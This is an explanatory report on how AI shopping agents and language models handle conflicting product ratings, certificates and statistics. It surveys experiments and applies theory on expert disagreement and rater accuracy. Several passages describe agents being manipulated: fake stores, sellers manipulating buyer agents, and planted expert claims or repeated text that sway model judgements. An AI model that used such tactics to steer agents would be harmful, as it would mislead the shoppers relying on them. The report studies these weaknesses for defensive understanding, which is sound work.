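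CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warns that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real stores and that shopping agents often can't tell the difference. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands. Another company, Podqi, found that over 18 per cent of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites. The share that led to fraud is probably lower, because an invalid address may simply not work. A fake shop can also copy the original's ratings and seals, so an agent has to confirm that the shop is real before relying on them.

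Looking further often takes extra steps, and agents may skip them. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a simulated test of eight language models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when their instruction was vague and inspecting product details had an artificial cost. Finding the report behind a certificate takes more work than checking a unit price, so the same tendency could do more harm there. Sumsub (2025) reports that buyer agents in a simulated market built by Microsoft and Arizona State University tended to take the first offer that was good enough. It also mentions successful manipulation by sellers.

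Agents may start from different facts. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) covers a study by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims and so benefits from showing that they need checking. Product.ai asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each, about products including sunscreen and mattresses. For 86 per cent of the questions, the answers contained a factual conflict that recurred when the question was repeated. An agent that consulted several chatbots would often have to settle disagreements about prices and specifications before it considered the ratings.

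The payment company Visa tested 22 AI agents, including some running on the newest models, by sending each on 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). The user, also an AI, had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them. An agent succeeded if it drew out the rest and bought something suitable. The average success rate was about 57 per cent. Agents running on a Gemini 4 model and on Meta's Muse Wonder did best, at 82 per cent, followed by a Claude agent at 76 per cent. The best OpenAI agent came sixth at 64 per cent. These scores measure how well agents find out what a user wants, so an agent could score highly without judging any rating well.

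### Statistics that cannot be true

Choosing between conflicting test reports is more like reading research than shopping. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on conflicting reports: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own estimate. The topics were customer retention, returns on advertising and the prevalence of a disease.

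One source, an analyst, presented its estimate in different ways. Sometimes it gave only a number. Sometimes it described a sound method, with or without statistics, and sometimes it used technical jargon that had nothing to do with the task. In the most revealing version, the method was sound but the statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent for retention among 2,400 customers. The correct margin is much wider:

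margin = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points either way

A margin of 0.03 points would need about 8 million customers.

The researchers measured how far the analyst pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) ÷ (analyst's estimate − others' average)

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one case, the other sources estimated retention at about 82 per cent and the analyst at 49 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, then gave an estimate of 52 to 55 per cent, which is an influence of more than 0.8.

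When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sound method greatly increased its influence, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74 per cent of that further increase, though they should have added nothing. For example, if the method alone gave a hypothetical influence of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. Irrelevant jargon had little effect, so the models responded to whether the method suited the question, but they largely failed to check whether the reported numbers were possible.

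When the models saw only the analyst's claim and were told to review its statistics, they often found the error. All six identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95 per cent of the time. Five of the six spotted the implausibly high correlation in the disease example at least 75 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20 per cent of the time. The advertising example had a p-value too small for the number of regions in the trial, and no model caught it more than 23 per cent of the time. But in the four-source threads, the models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12 to 29 per cent of cases. Even when they questioned it, they endorsed the analyst about half the time or more.

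Telling the models to verify the statistics did not solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley tried a general instruction to think critically, an instruction to check that each source's numbers were consistent, and a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The general instruction had no meaningful effect. The table shows how much influence the analyst had before and after the checklist when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

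| Model | Impossible statistics, before | Impossible statistics, after | Valid statistics, before | Valid statistics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

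The researchers conclude that these prompts made the models sceptical of everything, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. This may be partly because the models find fault too easily. When they reviewed single claims, all six criticised every valid claim as well, so an instruction to look for flaws produces criticism whether or not there is a flaw.

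The models' internal activity points to another reason. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read that activity in Qwen and OLMo. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored about 0.87 at telling valid from impossible statistics when the claim stood alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the four-source thread. They could still tell suitable from unsuitable methods, scoring 0.83 and 0.92. If a model hasn't worked out which numbers are impossible, an instruction to be careful can only change how much weight it gives the whole claim. The researchers suggest that training encourages models not to check statistics, because published ones are nearly always consistent and checking them rarely helps.

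The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, so "sceptical of everything" is a little too strong for its results. With GPT-5.4, it cut the influence of impossible statistics by almost half and barely affected that of valid ones. But a designer would have to know the flaw in advance to write such a checklist. The more realistic instruction to check for consistency was clearly selective only with Claude Opus 4.5, where it reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05.

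An agent comparing sunscreens could easily run into this problem. If it read both Princeton Consumer Research's report and a consumer group's short summary, it might favour the report for its detailed method and precise figures, even though its SPF results were oddly uniform and therefore doubtful.

### Popular sources and repeated claims

An agent that can't check a claim might at least consider who made it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested in nearly 670,000 trials whether models do this. The 13 models, all of which now have successors, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and seven OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

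A model first answered a numerical question, such as what the ratio of pupils to teachers was in a given country and year. The researchers then told it that a named news site had given a figure that was a third, half, one, two or three times the true value, and it answered again. They chose 132 news sites that varied separately in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a combination of existing expert ratings.

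The models changed their answers by almost the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. The size of the change had an overall rank correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, both very weak. When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable one produced the larger change 51 or 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance.

When models changed a wrong answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1 per cent of all trials) than towards it (21.3 per cent). In another 8.2 per cent of trials, they abandoned a correct answer. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false claims but no better at distinguishing reliable sites. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92 per cent of the time, but its correlation with site reliability was only 0.03. A more capable model may detect an implausible figure, but it also needs information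 about which sites are reliable and must use it.

Asking the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again separated these two steps. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert ratings, so they were partly accurate. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models only partly used them. Asking for the ratings raised the correlation between answer changes and expert ratings to 0.09. Asking a model to check its first answer before changing it helped it keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning made it better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones. Instructing the models to combine old and new evidence in proportion to reliability made them more sensitive to reliability, but they also changed their answers too much.

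Prompts probably worked better here than in the test of impossible statistics because the models already knew something about well-known news sites and only had to recall it. They may know much less about a small certifier or testing laboratory, so asking an agent to rate the certifier first could produce a confident guess.

The type of source has a clearer effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight (downloadable) models pairs of contradictory claims about invented people, products and places. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, several of which have newer versions. Each claim was attributed to an invented source, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge of the source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured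 newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed these preferences. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice and a government agency's claim once, all 13 models favoured the repeated claim. The repetition shifted their answer probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points. When two different users made the claim in separate tables, the shift was 34 points. But when the claim appeared once with both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it.

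Shopping pages often repeat the same claims. A maker's statement that a sunscreen is SPF 50+ may appear on its own site, on five retailers' pages and in several blog posts, while the regulator's warning appears once. An agent that passed all these pages to a model like those in the study could favour the maker's claim. Removing duplicates first would help when the wording is identical, but rewritten copies are harder to recognise.

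Schuster and colleagues found that telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition but often didn't restore the original preferences. Training worked better. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with repeated text as it had given without it. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by 78 to 79 per cent and mostly preserved the model's preferences among sources. The models in this study had to answer without reasoning first, so a model that compares its sources step by step might do better.

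### Experts, majorities and stated track records

A rater's past accuracy is more useful than its fame, if an agent finds and uses that record. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B respond to a stated track record, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models from their companies in any of the source experiments here, though both companies have since released newer ones.

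Each model answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, then answered them again with an added sentence saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong answer. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to that wrong answer 41.1 per cent of the time overall when the sentence described the source as a subject expert, and 12.5 per cent of the time when it said that most people had chosen the answer. Gemma followed the expert most often (66 per cent) and GPT-5.4 least often (17 per cent).

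Following an expert can be sensible. The models got 49.9 per cent of the questions right when the prompt contained an irrelevant extra sentence. Their accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent when the expert was right and fell to 30.0 per cent when the expert was wrong. On these figures, the models would gain from following experts who are right more than about 36 per cent of the time. The danger is that the models had only a claim in the prompt that an expert had chosen the answer, and a seller could put the same claim on a product page.

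In another version, the sentence described the source as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model replaced a correct answer with the source's wrong one.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
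| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A high figure in the last column isn't necessarily bad. Without any cue, the models were right about half the time. Suppose that a model and a source make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong answers. When they disagree, the odds that the source is right rather than the model are:

odds in favour of the source = odds that the source is right ÷ odds that the model is right

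A source that is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a model that is right half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so the source's answer is nine times as likely to be correct. If the source is right 20 per cent of the time, the model's answer is four times as likely to be correct.

By this standard, Gemma responded most sensibly, even though it adopted more wrong answers from the 90 per cent source than the other models did. Qwen did worst because it followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one. GPT-5.4 was hard to mislead, but it barely responded to the track record, so it might fail to use a good rater's advice. The calculation is only a rough guide, since a model may be more certain of some answers than others. Real raters also seldom come with a figure for how often they are right.

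### Conflicting certificates remain untested

None of these experiments has agents choose products using conflicting sources. The shopping tests usually give each product one average rating, and the tests with conflicting claims don't involve choosing a product.

| Study | Newest models tested | Conflict between sources | Choice of a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes, in a mock shop |
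| Cherep and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes, in a mock shop |
| Visa's test, in Roberts | Gemini 4, Muse Wonder | No | Yes |
| Pradhan and Goley | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, among four sources | No |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with the model's own answer | No |
| Schuster and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Yes, between two or three sources | No |
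| Ravikiran and Vohra | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 | Yes, with the model's own answer | No |

No test gave an agent two certificates that disagreed, or a certificate and a failed laboratory test, and let it complete a real purchase. None measured whether an agent would look up a certificate in the certifier's records, notice that two ESG ratings covered different matters, or count two labels as one because both relied on the same laboratory. All the source experiments used questions with a known or agreed answer. For credence attributes such as the treatment of workers, researchers would have to establish the truth before they could say which rater an agent should have followed.

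The older results may not hold for current agents, because even a small update can change how a model shops. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in ACES switched from the bottom row to the top row, and its purchases shifted noticeably between products. A shop or consumer group that relied on tests of the preview version would have been wrong about how the official release shops.

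Researchers could base a direct test on the sunscreen dispute. An agent would shop for an SPF 50+ sunscreen and find a maker's certificate showing 64, a consumer group's result of 4, and several other brands made with the same base formula. The researchers could vary how detailed each report was, how many pages repeated the maker's figure, and how many steps it took to reach the laboratory's accreditation record. They would then record what the agent bought, which documents it opened first, and whether it told the user about the result of 4.

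## Which raters deserve more weight?

An agent that can't find out how a factory treats its workers can still learn something about the organisations that rate it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson with a similar problem can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert too. Unlike Goldman's layperson, an AI agent may know a lot about how laboratories test sunscreen. It can also check a report's arithmetic, but it can't visit the factory or run the test, so it depends on others for the facts.

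### Five kinds of evidence about a rater

Goldman lists five things a layperson can consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick and polished answers are much weaker evidence, since they may only show practice at debating. In the Lean Screen dispute, CHOICE answered the maker's objections by sending a different batch to a second laboratory. An agent should give a response like that more weight than a well-written statement of confidence.

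Third-party appraisals include degrees, professional qualifications and, for certifiers, accreditation. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that the candidate uses the methods and accepts the facts they consider basic. So accreditation can't correct a mistake that the accreditors also make. If the approved way of auditing factories misses forced overtime, every accredited auditor may miss it.

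On raters' interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded research on more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a similar gap appeared among the auditors in Gujarat, where repeat readings confirmed that the auditors paid by the companies they audited were wrong. An agent should also consider whether a rating serves the rater's interests. If a company pays a rater, the rater's praise of that company is weak evidence, but its criticism is fairly strong evidence.

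Goldman notes that a bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it. Most ESG raters, for example, sell to investors, so they gain if their scores appear to predict returns.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but can check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. After several correct predictions, the layperson has good reason to trust the astronomer's next one. The astronomer's students and the colleagues the astronomer recommends then deserve some trust too.

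*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and doubts that a layperson who judges the experts will reliably reach a better-justified belief. That may be right when two experts have similar credentials and unknown track records. But raters often differ more obviously, as when one publishes its test report and the other refuses to.

### When equally reliable raters disagree

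If all this evidence favours neither of two raters and they still disagree, they face what philosophers call the problem of peer disagreement. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends who have often split restaurant bills in their heads. When they have disagreed, each has been right about half the time. Tonight one gets $43 a person and the other gets $45, and neither is more tired or more confident than usual. Christensen thinks each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely.

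Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" with an example. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose that, contrary to this view, one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right in each disagreement. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that the other was a worse judge. Elga considers this conclusion absurd because the friend has not learned any of the official results.

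An agent could easily make the mistake of judging raters by its own impressions of the companies. If it marked a rater down for every difference, it would conclude that the best raters were those that shared its impressions.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence behind the opinions. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2 for a claim. One puts the probability at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, even though one of them read the evidence correctly. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9. If they meet and settle on 0.8, then on the equal weight view 0.8 is a reasonable belief, although neither had a reasonable belief before they met.

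Kelly instead proposes counting both the original evidence and the opinions. The person who correctly arrived at 0.2 should still move up a little, because a capable person's disagreement suggests a possible mistake. As more people reach their opinions independently, the opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the original evidence.

Kelly and Elga can both justify giving less weight to an absurd answer. In Kelly's version of the restaurant case, one friend calculates a single share as $450, which is more than the whole bill. Kelly's view easily justifies discounting that answer, since the bill itself is strong evidence against it. Elga discusses a similar case, with answers of $28 and $280, and replies that the weights should depend on the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, each friend would have said that an absurd-looking answer is probably the wrong one,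 so giving it less weight is consistent with the equal weight view.

The two views lead to the same choice for an agent that sees only the scores. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people chose 0.2 and 0.8 may reasonably settle on 0.5, and compares such opinions to readings from two thermometers whose workings nobody can inspect. An agent that has only two scores for the same quality, and no reason to trust one rater more, should therefore weight them equally.

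Kelly's view is the better guide once the agent can read the reports. Suppose two laboratories with equally good track records measure a sunscreen at SPF 60 and SPF 20, and the first report contains a statistically impossible figure. The agent should settle on a value much closer to 20 than to 40, the average. Elga's view could lead to the same answer if the agent had decided in advance that impossible figures are a sign of error. Language models spot impossible statistics more easily when they check one claim at a time, so an agent should examine each report separately before comparing the scores.

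When raters disagree about what matters, an agent should follow the user's values and use the raters' reliability only to settle questions of fact. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of the moral questions connected with it. Ann doesn't consider Beth equally reliable on abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about so many related matters. An agent that chose ESG raters this way would favour those whose idea of good conduct matched its own, and its developer's values could end up deciding the purchase.

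### Followers who repeat a leader

Goldman objects to settling these disputes by siding with the majority of raters. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each is exactly as accurate as the guru.

Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. If raters X and Y both support a claim, the strength of their joint support is:

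combined ratio = X's ratio × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

Suppose X praises 80 per cent of good makers and 20 per cent of bad ones, a ratio of 4. If Y repeats everything X publishes, Y agrees with all of X's praise for both good and bad makers, so the second factor is 1 and the combined ratio is still 4. The same is true if Y repeats only 40 per cent of X's praise for each group. But if Y looks into each maker and agrees with 80 per cent of X's praise for good makers and 40 per cent of X's praise for bad ones, the second factor is 2 and the combined ratio is 8.

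A rater can add information even if it uses another rater's work. Goldman allows that someone may start from another person's reasons, look for problems the other person overlooked, and agree only after ruling them out. An ESG analyst who starts with the company's report and then checks it against court records is partly independent of an analyst who only reads the report.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that a follower's opinion can add something, for example if the follower chose its leader carefully. If a supermarket compares ten certifiers' records and then adopts one certifier's verdicts, its choice is some evidence that this certifier is good. An agent should count that choice once, however many products the supermarket then labels.

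Raters can also duplicate each other without contact. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are known to respond to evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. This would apply to two raters that use the same formula on the same company report. A small group of raters with separate sources can therefore deserve more weight than a much larger group that shares its sources.

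### Raters that no outcome can test

A rater has a track record only if its ratings can be compared with outcomes. Credit ratings can be, because anyone can later count how many borrowers with each grade defaulted. If top-rated borrowers default more often than low-rated ones, something is wrong with the ratings.

Even this test needs a lot of data. Suppose a rater's top grade means that 0.2 per cent of borrowers are expected to default within a year. If that rate is correct and defaults are independent, an agent that follows 100 such borrowers for a year has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no defaults. If the true rate is 1 per cent, five times as high, the chance is still about 37 per cent. A year without defaults is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely at the rater's rate as at the higher one. With 5,000 borrowers, the agent would expect 10 defaults at the lower rate and 50 at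 the higher, a difference that is easy to detect.

An ESG rating can't be checked against a single event, as a credit rating can be checked against default. An agent could count oil spills, fines, strikes or lost court cases, but each count covers only part of what the rating measures, and all of them miss companies that hide abuses well. A rating of a company's exposure to risk is somewhat easier to test than a rating of its conduct, because risks such as floods or new carbon taxes eventually affect its profits if they occur.

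An agent can test a rater on facts that are already public. It could take 100 of the rater's entries on matters such as whether the chief executive also chairs the board, check them against public records, and count the errors. A rater that often gets these wrong is probably careless elsewhere too. A perfect score shows that the rater can copy public records accurately, but it is much weaker evidence that the rater can detect underpaid subcontractors.

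### Accuracy estimated from agreement alone

Statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for doing this with patients' medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, the method alternates between two steps. One estimates the right answer in each case, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. The other compares each rater's answers with those estimates and updates that rater's estimated error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

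In a simplified example, three certifiers judge the same 100 factories, half of which treat their workers well. Each certifier is as likely to be wrong about a good factory as about a bad one. A and B agree on 74 factories, A and C on 66, and B and C on 62. With these simplifications, a short calculation can replace the repeated steps. Define a certifier's edge as how far it beats guessing:

edge = 2 × accuracy − 1

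A certifier that is always right has an edge of 1, and one that guesses has an edge of 0. If two certifiers make independent errors, their edges determine how often they agree:

2 × share of agreement − 1 = first certifier's edge × second certifier's edge

The three pairs give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge:

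A's edge² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

A's edge is therefore 0.8, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C, so the agent can tell that A deserves the most trust without anyone visiting a factory.

The result depends on what *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels (2024)* calls the method's key assumption, that the raters' answers are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose instead that B and C both copy their verdicts from the companies' own reports, which are right 70 per cent of the time, while A makes its own inspections and is still right 90 per cent of the time. B and C now agree on all 100 factories, and each agrees with A on 66. The calculation goes badly wrong:

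| Certifier | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, which inspects | 90% | 66% |
| B, which copies company reports | 70% | 100% |
| C, which copies company reports | 70% | 100% |

The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overrates B and C, which make the same mistakes, and underrates A, which avoids them. An agent that relied on these estimates would ignore the only certifier that had seen the factories.

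An agent should be suspicious of an estimate of exactly 100 per cent, but it doesn't prove that raters copied. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that the standard calculation often produces implausible probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and that the 1979 paper has examples. The method also doesn't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, because three certifiers that were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree with each other just as often as those in the first example. The agent has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

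Language models that act as judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Weighting the judges by their estimated accuracy, including with Dawid and Skene's method, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that such judges share training data and model families. An agent therefore gains little by asking several models which rater to believe.

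Inspecting a few factories can show which certifier is more reliable, even when agreement between certifiers is misleading. In the example with the copied reports, A disagrees with B and C about 34 factories and is right about 27 of them. If someone inspected ten of the disputed factories at random, about eight of the inspections would support A. Inspecting factories on which all three agreed would be less useful for deciding which certifier to trust, because they would all be right or wrong together.

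### What to ask about any rater

An agent usually can't order an inspection, but it can look for answers to six questions about a rater.

| Question | Reason to give more weight | Reason to give less weight |
|---|---|---|
| What did it measure? | The quality the user cares about | A substitute, such as whether the company has a written policy |
| When did it measure it? | Recently, on the product now on sale | Years ago, or on a development sample |
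| Who did the measuring? | A body with experience and accreditation for that particular test | The company itself, or a rater that repeats another's result |
| Who paid? | Readers, or a fund that the company doesn't control | The company, which also chose the rater |
| What happens if the rater is wrong? | It loses money, customers or its licence | It accepts no responsibility for errors |
| How often does it say no? | It regularly refuses applicants or gives poor scores | Nearly everyone passes |

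A certifier's pass rate can limit how much evidence its certificate provides. Suppose half of a certifier's applicants are bad and it passes 95 of every 100. At most 50 of those 95 can be good, so it must have passed at least 45 of the 50 bad applicants. The certificate's likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for good applicants divided by the pass rate for bad ones, is therefore at most 100/90, or about 1.1. If the certifier passed only 60 of every 100, the ratio could be as high as 5.

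An agent can't judge a certifier by its pass rate alone. A strict certifier may pass most applicants because bad companies don't bother to apply, while one that decided by coin toss would refuse half its applicants and tell the agent nothing about them. The agent should therefore look at why the certifier refused applicants and whether it later withdrew any certificates. Withdrawing one from a large paying client after finding a violation shows that the certifier will accept a loss to enforce its standard.

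## How should an agent combine scores for the same quality?

After an agent decides which raters to trust, it has to combine their scores into one judgement. The methods below are for raters that assess the same quality, such as how well a maker treats its workers, and disagree only because they measure it imperfectly. When raters value different things, no formula can resolve their disagreement without the user's priorities.

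### Putting the scores on one scale

Of the seven ESG ratings in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, ISS's runs from 1 to 4, MSCI's from 0 to 10 and the others from 0 to 100. Sustainalytics rates risk, so a higher score is worse. Berg and colleagues reversed its scores by subtracting each from 100.

A negative correlation between two raters' scores suggests that one scale runs backwards. *A joint model of correlated ordinal and continuous variables* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RepRisk's ten-point ratings and the scores of both Refinitiv and Sustainalytics. An agent should check a rater's documentation before reversing its scale, because the two raters may really disagree.

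Cesarone, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Managing ESG Ratings Disagreement in Sustainable Portfolio Selection*, rescaled four raters' scores so that each rater's lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. This method is sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose two raters both put nearly all companies between 40 and 60, but one of them also gave a single company 0 and another 100. Ten points then become 0.1 for that rater and 0.5 for the other, so the second rater counts five times as much. Standard scores are less fragile:

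standard score = (score − rater's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the rater's scores

An agent should calculate each rater's average and standard deviation using only the companies that both raters cover. If one rater covers only large companies and the other also covers small ones, their averages describe different groups.

Rescaling can't change what a score measures. One of the four scores that Cesarone and colleagues combined, Bloomberg's, measures how much a company discloses, so it doesn't belong in an average about conduct. Another, from S&P Global, compares each company with others in its industry, so a +1 for an oil company means it is good compared with other oil companies. Raters also seem to disagree about whole industries. If their errors were independent from one company to the next, averaging over an industry would cancel most of them, but *Peer Group Matters* (2026)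 found that averaging did not bring the raters closer together. An agent's comparison is more reliable when both makers are in the same industry, because a rater's mistake about the industry affects both.

### A model of noisy raters

Let *q* be a maker's true quality, on a scale where makers average 0 and have a variance of 1. A simple model of a rater's standard score *x* is:

x = √ρ·q + √(1 − ρ)·e

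Here *e* is the rater's own error, which also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and is independent of quality and of every other error. With these weights, each rater's scores have a variance of 1, and any two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0.54, the average among the six ESG raters in the 2014 data, true quality explains 54 per cent of the variation in a rater's scores and error explains the other 46 per cent.

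To estimate *q*, the agent can divide each score by √ρ, which gives a direct reading of quality with an error variance of (1 − ρ)/ρ. The precision of a reading is 1 divided by its variance, so each reading has a precision of ρ/(1 − ρ). Before it sees any scores, the agent knows only that makers average 0 with a variance of 1, which counts as one more reading of 0 with a precision of 1. When errors are independent and follow a bell curve, precisions add up, so with *n* raters:

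total precision = 1 + nρ/(1 − ρ)

variance of the estimate = 1 ÷ total precision = (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ + nρ)

The best estimate is the average of all the readings, weighted by their precision:

estimate = √ρ × (sum of scores) ÷ (1 − ρ + nρ)

In the earlier invented example, three raters gave maker A +1.2, +0.9 and −0.3, and maker B +0.5, +0.6 and +0.4. The sums are 1.8 and 1.5. With ρ at 0.54, √ρ is 0.735 and the denominator is 0.46 + 1.62, or 2.08. The estimates are therefore 0.64 for A and 0.53 for B. Each estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.46/2.08), or 0.47.

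The estimate for A is slightly higher than its average score of 0.6. Noise partly cancels in an average, so averages of three scores vary less than single scores, and an average of 0.6 is more impressive than a single score of 0.6. A score of 0.6 from one rater would give an estimate of only 0.44.

The two estimates differ by 0.11, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.47 × √2, or 0.67. The chance that A is really better is therefore about 56 per cent, so an agent that reported A as the more responsible maker would be wrong in about 44 per cent of such cases. To be 90 per cent sure, the agent would need a gap of about 0.8 between the two average scores, eight times the current gap.

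### Errors that raters share

The model treats everything the raters have in common as true quality. Suppose instead that 0.20 of the 0.54 comes from an error *c* that all the raters make about a maker, for example because they all believed its report:

x = √0.34·q + √0.20·c + √0.46·e

Each maker has its own value of *c*. The estimates fall to 0.50 for A and 0.42 for B, their standard deviations rise to 0.71, and the chance that A is better drops to 53 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would now require a gap of about 1.5 between the average scores.

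More raters would help much less than before. If *s* is the part of the correlation that comes from shared error, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = 1 − n(ρ − s) ÷ (1 − ρ + nρ)

As *n* grows, this approaches s/ρ, which is 0.37 here, so the standard deviation never falls below about 0.61.

| Number of raters | Standard deviation, no shared error | Standard deviation, shared error of 0.20 |
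|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.61 |

Three independent raters are better than any number of raters with this shared error. Clemen and Winkler (1985) established the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each further source can fall very fast. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a standard formula for that smaller number:

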